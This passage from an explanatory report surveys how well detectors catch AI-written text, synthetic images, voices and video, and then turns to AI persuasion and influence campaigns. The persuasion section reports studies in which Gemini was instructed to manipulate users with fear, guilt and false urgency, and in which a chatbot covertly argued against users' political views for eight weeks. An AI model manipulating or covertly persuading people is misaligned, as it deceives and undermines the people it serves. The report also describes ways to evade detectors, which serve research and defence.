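where *I* measures how different the two sources are and *o*(*n*) is a correction that becomes negligible relative to *n*. Any lasting difference is therefore detectable eventually. The cost can be high, because the number of samples in their theorem grows with 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples it. A platform with a thousand posts from one account can collect that many. A teacher with one essay can't, and the sentences of an essay aren't independent.

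*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that the two results are compatible because one concerns how close the sources are and the other how much evidence there is. Current tests support the optimists for ordinary chatbot text. The first limit also sets a minimum for TV, which must be at least the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Pangram detected all 297 of Epoch AI's basic-prompt passages and flagged none of the human ones, so even after allowing for chance, TV for those sources is probably above 0.98. These models are much better than GPT-2, but their default writing is still easy to recognise, probably because companies train them to be good assistants, not to write like a random person.

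Sadasivan and colleagues' concern is more relevant when somebody tries to reproduce human writing. The results for the base models that Xu and colleagues tested and for the imitations of scientists both suggest this. But a missed text doesn't prove that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is small, since a better detector might have caught it.

AUROC can also hide a practical failure. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), heavy rewriting cut the share of AI texts that one open classifier flagged from 99.5% to 67.5%, but its AUROC fell by only 0.133. Many rewritten texts still scored higher than human ones but fell below the fixed threshold for flagging. Hans and colleagues also found that AUROC is often a poor guide to performance at false positive rates below 1%.

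### Who gets falsely accused

The best-known evidence of bias against non-native English speakers is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays they had collected from the TOEFL English exam. As Schnell recounts, the average false positive rate was 61.3%, and 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, so AI assistance made the essays look more human to the detectors. The essays that all seven detectors flagged had especially low perplexity, which fits the explanation that a limited vocabulary makes text look predictable.

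That figure no longer fairly describes the best detectors. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the same 91 essays, none of 3,907 by English learners in American schools, and 0.09% of 5,600 by students at Asian universities. Schnell also cites a study of essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, which found no evidence of bias in detectors built for that exam. Both results show that the bias isn't inevitable, but they come from people testing their own detectors, and the GRE study doesn't show how a general product would perform.

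Most research on detecting AI text covers English and other languages with plenty of data, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Emi and Spero report accuracies of 98.1% to 99.95% in seven more languages, including Chinese and Russian. If half the texts were written by humans, 98.1% accuracy could mean a false positive rate as high as 3.8%. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), the detector Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of human-written articles.

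Flag rates also differ between academic fields, but the cause is uncertain. In Karr and colleagues' sample, Pangram flagged 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023–2025, compared with 2.1% in chemistry. The researchers don't count these as false positives, because some authors may have used AI. AI use seems the likelier explanation, since Pangram flagged none of the 152 theology and political science abstracts from 2013–2015. That would be almost impossible if it wrongly flagged a quarter of such writing. Human style may also have changed since then, partly through exposure to chatbots.

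Small error rates add up when one person submits several texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates for single essays and higher ones for whole applications. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of essays and its errors are independent, an honest applicant with six essays has about a 3% chance of at least one flag. Counting "mixed" verdicts and low-confidence results as AI use raised GPTZero's false positive rate per essay about tenfold. How an admissions office interprets results can therefore matter as much as which detector it uses.

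### When a person and a model both write

A detector may be correct to label a text "mixed." Schnell imagines one writer who asks AI only to correct the grammar, another who takes an AI outline but writes every sentence, and a third who supplies the argument and then reworks an AI draft. Whether each essay counts as AI-written depends on whether the rule concerns the ideas, the structure or the words. A score of "98% AI-generated" doesn't settle this. It could be a probability, the share of sentences that look AI-written, or the classifier's raw output on a scale of 100.

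Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite human abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of the later ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The prompt asked for prose that sounded more human and didn't limit the model to correcting grammar, so the detectors were correct to flag text in which a model had chosen many of the words. Karr and colleagues go too far in presenting these results as punishment of acceptable editing. Whether an author who edits this way has done anything wrong depends on the journal's rules.

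The Arabic study used lighter changes. Originality.ai classified 88% of human-written articles as AI after Mistral or Gemma models had slightly polished them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reaches a similar conclusion about conference rules that let reviewers use AI to polish their reviews but not to generate them.

Good detectors also disagree about published articles. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second AI or mixed. The comparison doesn't show which detector was right, because only the journalists know how they wrote the articles.

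Schnell proposes collecting better evidence. A teacher can look at drafts and notes, or ask a student to defend the argument against a new example. Questioning the student tests whether they understand the work, which is often what the teacher wanted to know, but it takes time and can disadvantage nervous speakers. Emi and Spero themselves strongly discourage using Pangram as the sole basis for judging academic misconduct.

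### A false positive rate that holds elsewhere

Detectors need a stated false positive rate that holds for writers, languages and AI models that their developers never saw. For a limit of 0.1%, the requirement would be

FPR(*g*) ≤ 0.1% for every group *g*,

where a group might be Arabic journalists or Brazilian students writing in English. To support the claim with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 human texts from each group without a single false positive. Twenty groups would require 60,000 texts. Old archives are a convenient source, but developers may have trained on them, and they don't show how people write now. Some of the texts would have to be new and written under supervision.

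The tester should fix the detector's version and threshold first, then measure true positive rates on text from models released later. To choose the threshold, Jabarian and Imas suggest setting a "policy cap" on false positives, then comparing how much AI text each detector catches within it. The tester should report results separately for plain, translated, humanized and partly human texts, and give a written definition of "AI-written" for the last group. Vendors can update their products without notice, so the test would have to be repeated regularly.

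Pangram's test on American school essays comes closest to showing a low false-positive rate for a single group. It produced no false positives in 3,907 essays, which is enough to support a rate below 0.1%, but the company ran the test itself, on one kind of English writing. Emi and Spero mention keeping the 91 TOEFL essays out of the training data, but don't mention doing the same with the school essays.

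## Detecting synthetic images, voices and video that carry no mark

An image, recording or video contains far more data than an essay, so a generator can leave traces in more places. But compression destroys many of these traces, and new generators leave different ones. Forensic detectors therefore have to work on material unlike their training data. According to the EU Code, forensic detection is not yet mature enough to meet the Code's marking rules.

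### Traces in pixels, sound and movement

Many image generators build a small picture and then enlarge it. This step computes neighbouring pixels from the same few values, which leaves regular relationships between them that a camera doesn't produce. A Fourier transform, which breaks a picture down into repeating patterns of different widths, can show them as unusual peaks. Synthetic speech has similar flaws. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) mentions breaks in the phase of the sound wave and distortions of the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another.

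Other methods look for mistakes in the scene. All the shadows in a sunlit picture should fit one position of the sun, and parallel edges should converge on one vanishing point. In video, software can track how each part of the picture moves between frames and look for objects that change shape. A speaker's lips should close for the sounds *p*, *b* and *m*.

Some detectors also check whether the content makes sense. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) has a model write a caption for each picture, because captions of AI-made images often describe impossible things, such as a flying bus. This check doesn't help when the fake shows a plausible scene, such as the fake photograph of Mitch McConnell in hospital, which would have had an ordinary caption.

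### One detector from training to verdict

Many recent detectors start from a large vision or audio model that has already learned general features from huge collections. A typical example is PE-518, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, built as a baseline for comparison:

1. Take Perception Encoder, a pretrained vision model that turns a picture of 518 by 518 pixels into a list of numbers describing it.
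2. Add two small layers that turn those numbers into a score from 0 to 1.
3. Train the whole network on real and AI-made images from three public collections.
4. Keep the version that is most accurate on a separate set of validation images.
5. To check a new picture, resize it, compute its score and report AI if the score is above 0.5.

Training uses focal loss, a penalty that concentrates on difficult examples:

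loss = −(1 − *p*)^γ × ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the detector gives to the right answer, and γ sets how strongly to discount easy examples. With γ at 2, a common choice, an image with *p* = 0.9 adds about 0.001 to the loss and one with *p* = 0.1 adds about 1.87. The second image therefore counts nearly 1,800 times as much as the first, compared with about 22 times without the discount.

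The detector PE-518 had an average balanced accuracy of 95% on eight existing test collections. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI images flagged and the share of real images passed, so guessing scores 50%. On a new collection of fakes that had circulated online, PE-518 scored 60.6%. It wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real photographs but caught only 22.8% of the fakes.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar fakes

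In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested three open-source detectors each for video, audio and images on files that people had found suspicious. The files comprised 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, mostly from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service. Compared with the detectors' original tests, the average AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images.

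The best commercial tools did better, correctly classifying 78% of videos, 89% of audio recordings and 82% of images. Their makers had not seen the test files. The audio figure may be too high, because when the team couldn't trace a recording's source, it labelled the recording fake only if at least two commercial detectors flagged it. But people tended to submit files they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a random sample of uploads.

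The newer image test from Yu and colleagues follows news events. Automated searches look for suspicious pictures in news reports, fact checks and social media posts, and human reviewers confirm the evidence for each one. The October 2026 release has 600 AI-made or AI-edited images and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. All ten conventional image detectors had lower balanced accuracy on this release than their averages on earlier collections. The test can include only fakes for which somebody has published evidence, and fakes that nobody has noticed may be even harder to detect.

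*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 97% across seven benchmarks, including several made of images from the internet. This is a strong result, but PE-518 averaged 95% on earlier benchmarks before it failed on circulating fakes.

Video detectors do even worse. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine generators the first frames of real clips showing wars, disasters and other crises to build RA-Bench, a set of 1,830 real clips and 16,056 fakes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real clips, seven conventional detectors caught an average of 2.8–7.5% of fakes, depending on the generator. Flagging 5% of clips at random would have caught 5% of fakes. Earlier rankings were also a poor guide to performance on RA-Bench, where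 one detector fell from second place to sixth.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps only with some generators. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) describes a detector that uses pixels, frequencies and movement together. It reports 86% accuracy on one generator missing from the detector's training data, but weak results on Sora and Veo. Accuracy was 37% on one set of videos generated from still images.

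Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER) for speech, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts fakes. Finding that threshold requires knowing which recordings are fake, which a bank screening its calls doesn't know. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested what happens when a detector keeps its original threshold. The detector's EER was 0.21% on the type of data it was trained on and 11.2% on a collection of recordings from the internet. At the original threshold, it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in that collection.

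The table compares detectors' results on earlier data with those on newer or different data. In the RA-Bench row, the earlier figure is an average from two other benchmarks.

| Medium and test | Detector | Measure | Earlier data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Chandra and colleagues | NPR | AUC | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Images, Yu and colleagues | PE-518 | Balanced accuracy | 95.0% | 60.6% |
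| Speech, Chandra and colleagues | AASIST | AUC | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Speech, Zhou and Wang | SSL-AASIST | Equal error rate (lower is better) | 0.21% | 11.2% |
| Video, Chandra and colleagues | GenConViT | AUC | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Video, Liang and colleagues | Average of seven | AUC | 0.84 | 0.44–0.57 |

Zhou and Wang also tried seven ways of correcting the scores without knowing which recordings were fake. They proved that a correction that keeps the scores in the same order can't change the equal error rate, although it can improve results at a fixed threshold. The most successful correction reduced the share of genuine speech rejected from 78.7% to 47.3%. On another collection, where 96% of the recordings were fake, the same correction made the detector accept every fake, because the correction depends on there being roughly equal numbers of real and fake recordings.

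The best evidence that speech detectors can generalise comes from *Teffic-Audio* (2026), which reports an equal error rate of 1.45% over 14 test sets combined. It attributes this more to the choice of training data than to the design of the network. Using one threshold for all 14 sets is harder than using a separate one for each, but choosing it still required knowing which recordings were fake. Good results on several sets don't guarantee good results on the next. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) cites a detector with error rates of 0.18% and 0.03% on two English collections and 31.94% on a Mandarin one.

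### Compression and shortcuts

JPEG compression can erase a trace without visibly changing the picture. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. If it rounds to the nearest 10, a coarse pattern with a strength of 84 becomes 80 and remains visible, but a faint trace with a strength of 3 becomes 0. Platforms often compress and resize uploaded pictures, which may remove the faint patterns that some detectors rely on.

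Liang and colleagues simulated this by converting videos to another format and back, halving their width and height, reducing the frame rate and adding a news badge. Across five configurations of detectors based on language models, the average share of fakes caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Adding only the badge to converted videos reduced the share from 29.9% to 14.0%. These detectors may have learned to associate such graphics with real footage.

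A feature that separates real from fake only in a particular dataset is called a shortcut. If every real training image is a JPEG and every fake is uncompressed, a network can get a perfect score by recognising JPEGs. It will then accept any fake saved as a JPEG. Liang and colleagues tried to avoid this by encoding real and generated videos the same way.

Skyra, a detector that receives the time of each frame along with the picture, relied on a shortcut. On fakes that had fooled five human reviewers, its two versions had balanced accuracies of 72.0% and 74.5%. When plain frame numbers replaced the times, both fell to 53.7%. The times may have helped by revealing a clip's length, since the real clips averaged ten seconds and the generated ones lasted two to eight.

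Some detectors also have more trouble with fakes that start from real material. With one video generator, the five detector configurations caught an average of 70.5% of fakes made from text alone, 42.7% when the generator also received a real first frame, and 28.3% when it received real first and last frames. Animating a real news photograph can therefore produce a fake that these detectors are more likely to miss, even if its maker isn't trying to evade them.

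### Finding a small edit

Detection software that gives a whole picture a single score can miss a small edit. If somebody alters a patch of 100 by 100 pixels in a photograph of 2,000 by 2,000, the edit covers 0.25% of the picture. After the software shrinks the photograph to 518 pixels across, the patch is only about 26 pixels wide.

Localisation methods score many small regions separately and produce a map of the suspicious ones. A common measure of success divides the area where the map and the true edit overlap by the total area they cover together. If an edit covers 10,000 pixels and the map marks 12,000, 8,000 of them correctly, the score is 8,000/14,000, or 57%. Scoring more regions also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 independent regions and a false positive rate of 0.1% for each, an untouched photograph has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

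Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on 20 edited photographs for which they had the originals. They counted a pair as correct only if a system flagged the edited version and passed the original. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most systems accepted both versions as unedited. One edit removed two vehicles parked outside a shop, and somebody submitted the picture as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems told the edited picture apart from the original. The sample is small, and the systems only had to judge whether each picture had been edited, not find the altered area, which would be harder.

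Video detectors have a similar weakness because most assume that any manipulation affects a face and lasts for the whole clip. Chandra and colleagues found that accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which only some faces were fake.

### What people can see and hear

Measurements of how well people detect synthetic media vary widely, largely because researchers test them on different material. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 made in July 2025. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used pictures chosen to be difficult. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 172 people on both faces and cloned voices. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used recordings of scam calls, and *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz,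 Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) used short videos.

| Study | Material | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 85% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Faces, shown for under three seconds | 65% |
| Pavão | Difficult images | 54% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Cloned voices, played once | 54% |
| *Can You Tell It's AI?* | Voices in scam calls | 37.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Videos | 60% |

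In the scam-call study, listeners' measured ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart was about zero. Their score below 50% therefore reflects how they guessed more than what they heard.

Averages also hide large differences between generators. In a test by Liang and colleagues, reviewers recognised 75.8% of fakes from one open-source video generator but only 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. They also mistook 22.8% of the real clips for AI, an error that could lead people to dismiss footage of an actual disaster. In the portrait study, accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age.

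Confidence is a poor guide to whether somebody has recognised a cloned voice. In the study by Ivory and colleagues, participants were somewhat more confident when they were right about a face, but their confidence about voices did not predict whether they were right. They also knew that some of the material might be fake, a warning that an employee answering an ordinary call from the boss does not have.

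### Impersonation during a call

In early 2024, CNN reported that a finance worker paid out US$25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a loss of nearly €100 million at a bank whose chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer. According to *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026), US prosecutors allege that another group took about $129 million by using AI to mimic chief executives and using the identities of real lawyers.

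One defence is to ask the caller to do something that a face swap may handle badly, such as turning their head or covering their mouth. The request has to be random so an attacker can't prepare a recording. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 108 live sessions with six volunteers and two face-swapping tools. An existing detector had an AUC of 0.878 on a still face and 0.988 when averaged over a series of movements, without any retraining.

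The complete system accepted 2 of 72 attacks and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions. Turning away one genuine customer in nine would be costly for a bank, but a test with six people is too small to establish either rate precisely. One tool's fakes were harder to detect when the attacker covered part of the face than when the face was still, possibly because that tool has a feature for handling hands in front of the face. Each movement typically took longer in attack sessions, with medians of 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two tools against 3.1 for genuine users, though a slow connection could cause a similar delay.

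*CallShield* (2026) checks a secret key and ignores how the caller sounds. The receiving device sends a random 64-bit number, and the caller's device computes

response = HMAC(secret key, random number),

where HMAC is a cryptographic function whose output nobody can practically predict without the key. The system hides these messages in the call's audio as a watermark. A cloned voice can't produce the right response, and a recording of an old one fails because the number has changed. However, both sides must already share a key, so the method can't authenticate a lawyer whom the victim has never dealt with. It also proves only that the caller has the right device.

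For large payments, calling back on a known number is a simpler protection and doesn't depend on how convincing the fake is. Fraudsters have a motive to prevent that call. According to Brinsa, the fake lawyer in the alleged $129 million scheme gave the victim a reason not to ask anyone else.

### Deliberate evasion

The easiest way to evade a detector is to use a generator it wasn't trained on. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* reports tests in which detectors' performance collapsed on eight newer speech systems. Lowering a file's quality also takes little skill, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes of this kind defeated most open-source detectors.

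An attacker who has a copy of the detector can do much more. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid reduced one image detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 with tiny changes to the images, calculated from the detector's weights. Without access to the detector, they still reduced the AUC to 0.22. That detector is now old, but the method works on neural networks in general, so a developer who claims that a detector resists attack should test it against this method.

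### Retraining, ensembles and expert review

Retraining detectors on recent fakes helps if there are enough of them to train on. Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest. The best reached 86% accuracy on audio and 75% on video, close to the commercial tools, but image detectors hardly improved. Even after retraining, accuracy on videos with changes outside the face was 35% lower than on other videos. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) uses a generator to find realistic images near the detector's decision boundary and adds them to the training data. This beat a recent competing method by an average of 4.6%.

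An ensemble combines several detectors, which is useful when they make different mistakes. In *The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026), the two baseline systems had equal error rates of about 20% on an unfamiliar sound generator, while the best entries, which combined several systems, remained reliable. But an ensemble that flags everything any member flags produces more false alarms. If two detectors each have a false positive rate of 2% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is almost 4%.

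General-purpose AI models are now useful in an ensemble of detectors. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the circulating fakes collected by Yu and colleagues and wrongly flagged 1.6% of real photographs. It also caught 45 of the 94 fakes that every conventional detector had missed. Part of its advantage comes from reading captions and knowing about events. When the researchers cropped both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim out of 12 posts, detection across the eight general-purpose models fell by 45 percentage points. Some models may also have learned about particular fakes from published fact checks, which wouldn't help them detect new ones.

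Human experts can use evidence from outside the file. The analysts who labelled Chandra and colleagues' collection searched for the original source, compared clips with full-length recordings, and looked for impossible anatomy or lip movements that didn't match the speech. When the team leader rechecked a tenth of the files, the leader disagreed with the first label on 7–9% of them, depending on the medium. Chandra and colleagues infer from this that experts are at least 90% accurate, but two analysts can make the same mistake. The team also excluded files it couldn't resolve.

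WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic specialists. In a 2023 TED talk, WITNESS's director, Sam Gregory, described three audio recordings that people had dismissed as fake. The specialists concluded that one from Sudan was authentic. They couldn't reach a verdict on one from West Africa because of background noise and the poor quality of audio taken from Twitter. The third was of an Indian politician who denied it was real. The specialists built a model of his voice from almost an hour of his speech and found that the recording was at least partly real. This kind of analysis can help authenticate genuine evidence, but it's too slow and specialised for routine moderation.

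### A blind test on a later generator

A convincing detector would keep its false positive rate low and still catch most fakes from a generator that came out after its training. A reasonable target, at a threshold chosen before the generator's release, is

FPR ≤ 0.1% and TPR ≥ 90%.

The developer would hand over a frozen copy of the detector, and independent testers would wait for a new generator. They would then mix its output with new real files on the same subjects, compress and resize both in the same way, and check the detector's results against labels the developer had never seen. The real files have to be new because the way phone cameras process pictures also changes over time. Testers should report results separately for edited files and for each language.

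Published benchmarks are too small to establish very low false-positive rates. A detector with no false positives on RA-Bench's 1,830 real clips could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.16%. For a detector with none on the 638 photographs in the test by Yu and colleagues, the rate could be almost 0.5%. The commercial trial by Chandra and colleagues comes closest to the method needed, since the vendors hadn't seen the files. But it didn't report results separately for generators newer than the tools, and no tool reached 90% accuracy.

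## Influence campaigns and planted content

AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, and many people fear that it also makes propaganda more convincing. Even a perfect detector of synthetic media can't show whether a campaign changed anyone's beliefs. Propagandists can also target the models by publishing pages that chatbots later learn from or quote.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any influence meant to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how each works. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A chatbot uses rational persuasion when it lists a pension fund's real fees,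 and manipulation when it invents a deadline to hurry the customer, even if the fund is a good one. The EU's AI Act, however, bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discuss public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards instead. The researchers told the model to use manipulative cues such as fear, guilt and false urgency in some conversations, and gave it only a hidden goal in others. In the policy conversations, cues appeared in 30.3% of responses with the instruction and 8.8% without it, yet the two versions changed beliefs about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less belief change. Counting manipulative phrases therefore shows how often a model attempts manipulation,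 but is a poor measure of whether it works.

### What a paid conversation can do

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. In the average condition, the conversation moved their ratings 9.4 points relative to a control group. Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

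Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect by 27% over a plain instruction to be persuasive. Adding a second model, trained to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen candidate replies, raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched one version of GPT-4o. A propagandist with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a company's service.

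The more persuasive settings were usually less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. Falsehood itself may not have persuaded people, because the number of claims predicted the effect and the number of false claims did not improve the prediction. A model told to fabricate evidence was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

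*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had lied. At follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

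Attitudes also don't reliably predict action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The fact-based approach changed attitudes most but was the least effective of eight strategies at getting signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. The team found no correlation between effects on attitudes and on signing, but one experiment had only 15 conditions and the other eight, so the team could have missed a moderate correlation.

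*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement. Studies of AI persuasion are hard to compare, however. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some ask people how effective a message seems, which can overstate its actual effect.

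### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

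Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much opinions vary), which is too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations. In a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely got an opening. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject. The average effect of a campaign is

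average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached.

Covert persuasion reached about 51% of participants, so the effect on them was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07. That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words against 212. Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people had heard the covert arguments weeks earlier.

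Users were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. A company could give its chatbot more forceful instructions, but Velez and colleagues point out that this would make the effort easier to detect. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a small hidden instruction can quietly swing an election. We can conclude less from it about chatbots that people consult specifically about politics, or about networks of fake accounts.

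### Campaigns that few people saw

AI companies publish reports on the influence campaigns they find among their own users. Many rate a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which considers how many platforms it uses and whether its content spreads into real communities. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons. One campaign blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Most of the posts got little or no engagement, and OpenAI gave the activity the lowest rating. OpenAI has an interest in portraying opposition to data centres as foreign, but it acknowledges that the operators exploited existing public concerns.

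Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes larger operations. A commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and targeted all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official. Anthropic could not verify that figure and found no evidence that the campaign reached real communities. In Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at rural viewers. Videos matching this output appeared on several platforms, but again there was no evidence of a wider audience.

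Influence campaigns can now produce content very cheaply, but they still have trouble finding an audience. People working for Russian state media had less trouble because their outlets already had audiences. Anthropic traced text written with Claude to articles, social media posts and at least one broadcast, although one matching Telegram post had only about 2,000 views.

These reports can't confirm or refute the laboratory results, because the companies mostly measure how far content spread, while the experiments measure how a conversation affects someone who pays attention. Most of the reported content was also posts, articles and videos, which may persuade less than a nine-minute conversation. And a company sees only the campaigns that use its models and get caught. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says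 ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but a user who is refused may just go elsewhere. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen some banned users move to open-source models.

### Finding accounts that act together

A single fake account may look perfectly ordinary, but a hundred accounts under one operator usually leave a pattern. Investigators can search for it in five steps:

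1. Treat each account as a node in a network.
2. Record traces that accounts could share, such as a link, a distinctive phrase, an image or a repost within the same few minutes.
3. Draw an edge between two accounts that share a trace, and give more weight to rare or repeated matches.
4. Estimate how many matches chance would produce, and delete edges that do not clearly exceed that number.
5. Group the remaining accounts into clusters and have a person examine each one.

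Suppose 1,000 links circulate in a week, and one account posts 20 of them while another posts 30. If both chose at random, they would have 20 × 30 / 1,000, or 0.6, links in common on average. The chance of sharing eight or more would be about 1 in 40 million. Such a match is still not conclusive when many accounts are compared, because 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, and if all were this active, chance alone would produce about one such match.

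Real people also tend to share the same links at the same time, because supporters of the same party read the same newspapers and post after the same debate. A better comparison than random choice shuffles the data many times, keeping each account's number of posts and each link's popularity at each hour but changing who posted what. A cluster deserves attention if the shuffled versions almost never contain one as dense. Even then, it may be a trade union or a fan club whose members openly agreed to post together, so the investigator also has to show that the accounts hide who runs them.

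Repeated wording is one of the most useful signs that accounts are coordinated, and language models make it less reliable. Jia and Wang (2025) argue in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* that older fake accounts were easy to spot because they repeated simple messages, whereas AI can give each account its own wording. Software can compare meaning instead of exact words, but this also links real people who agree with each other. Detecting AI-written text from the content alone doesn't solve the problem, since many honest users also write with AI.

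Campaigns also leave traces in when they post and when their accounts were created. Anthropic found a network of about 70 fake news sites partly because the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, even though the operators had changed the tone for different regions. More than 250 supporting accounts were created in June and July 2025. OpenAI linked accounts to one another because they reposted the same material, quoted the same post within hours and had similar creation dates.

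Operators know about these methods. The Malaysian platform made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and it regularly changed their internet addresses. Random delays could hide shared timing, but they would make it harder to dominate a breaking story. An AI company may see one customer writing for dozens of invented people, which no social media platform can see directly, but it loses this advantage when the operator runs an open-weight model.

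### How planted pages reach an answer

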